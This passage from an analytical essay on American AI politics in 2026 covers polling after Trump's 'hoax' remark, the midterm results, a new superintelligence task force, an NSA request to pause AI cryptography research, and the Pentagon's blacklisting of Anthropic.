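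There is little sign that the "hoax" remark reassured Trump's supporters. Politico's poll found that most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, but the pollsters had begun interviewing people before Trump made the remark, so the result partly measures earlier opinion. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, though Republicans might have been even more worried without the remark. To measure its effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same Republicans the same question before and after 14 September, and no published poll seems to have done so.

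Trump may have been responding to voters rather than influencing them. Dispatches argues that by March he had begun to accept some regulation, on matters such as child safety and electricity bills, because discontent with technology companies was growing before the midterms. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, after the election, Bloomberg quoted him as telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He said on the same occasion that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, so he had not simply returned to the "hoax" position.

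Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about job losses, the effect of data centres on utility bills, and children's use of chatbots. Two months after the most widely read extinction warning in history, candidates still preferred to talk about harm that voters could see, as Trippenbach and colleagues would have advised.

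Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes in the 2026 midterms outside some local contests and ballot measures, but that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. That made strong legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result is weak evidence about AI. But if the new Congress passes strict rules, the alarm will have affected American law more than it affected any agreement with China.

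### State power with and without fear of AI

The American government took few exceptional powers in the autumn of 2026, although critics who fear an authoritarian turn expect governments to seize such powers after a warning about human survival. At the end of September, Trump invited AI executives to the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, which would in effect let the companies police themselves. The companies' leaders had been asking for more government control than the accord provided.

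On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Its announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups.

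The announcement gave the task force no power to search a company or halt a training run. The choice of an intelligence chief could still worry critics, because intelligence agencies work in secret and a temporary body can become permanent. Fear of AI was probably not the main motive, since Trump had called that fear a hoax three weeks earlier. He may have wanted to be seen doing something because voters were alarmed.

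An earlier order came closer to what the critics describe. In October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law giving the president power over industry, to make companies report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. He did this without a new vote in Congress. The requirement lasted less than 15 months. It ended soon after the alarm had faded, but only because the presidency changed hands.

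In early December 2026 The New York Times reported a more intrusive request by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to the report, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in encryption, which the companies had reported to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

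This resembles the critics' prediction in that the NSA, a secretive agency, cited a danger from AI and tried to control research without a public debate. But it made a request rather than an order, and the companies apparently did only part of what it wanted. The danger was also specific, since someone who can break encryption can read private messages and bank records. The NSA had sought similar control in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when fear of AI played no part. It pressed American academics then to let it review their cryptography papers before publication. AI gave it a stronger reason to make this kind of request.

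The government's harshest known move against an AI company arose from a dispute over how the government could use the company's models, not from an effort to protect people from AI. On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. Dispatches, which strongly opposes the decision, reports that they barred the company from government contracts and threatened the contracts of businesses that used its products. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons beyond human control. Defence officials argued that the military should be free to use software it had bought for any lawful purpose.

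The designation came before Mythos, the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation. The government justified it on national security grounds, and it punished a company for keeping limits on what its AI could do. So a government can use coercive powers over AI even without fear of the technology. This one case doesn't rule out that such fear could be enough in another, such as after a disaster that killed many people. A defender of the critics' argument could also say that fear of foreign enemies played a part in the February designation. If so, that would be a reason to watch for claims about rivals and military need at least as closely as for claims about extinction.

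The case also suggests that regulation does not always increase state power. According to Dispatches, other AI companies, including OpenAI and Musk's xAI, quickly offered the government what Anthropic had refused. A supplier's contract terms give little protection against surveillance when a competitor will accept looser ones. A law forbidding those uses would have bound the government whichever company it bought from.
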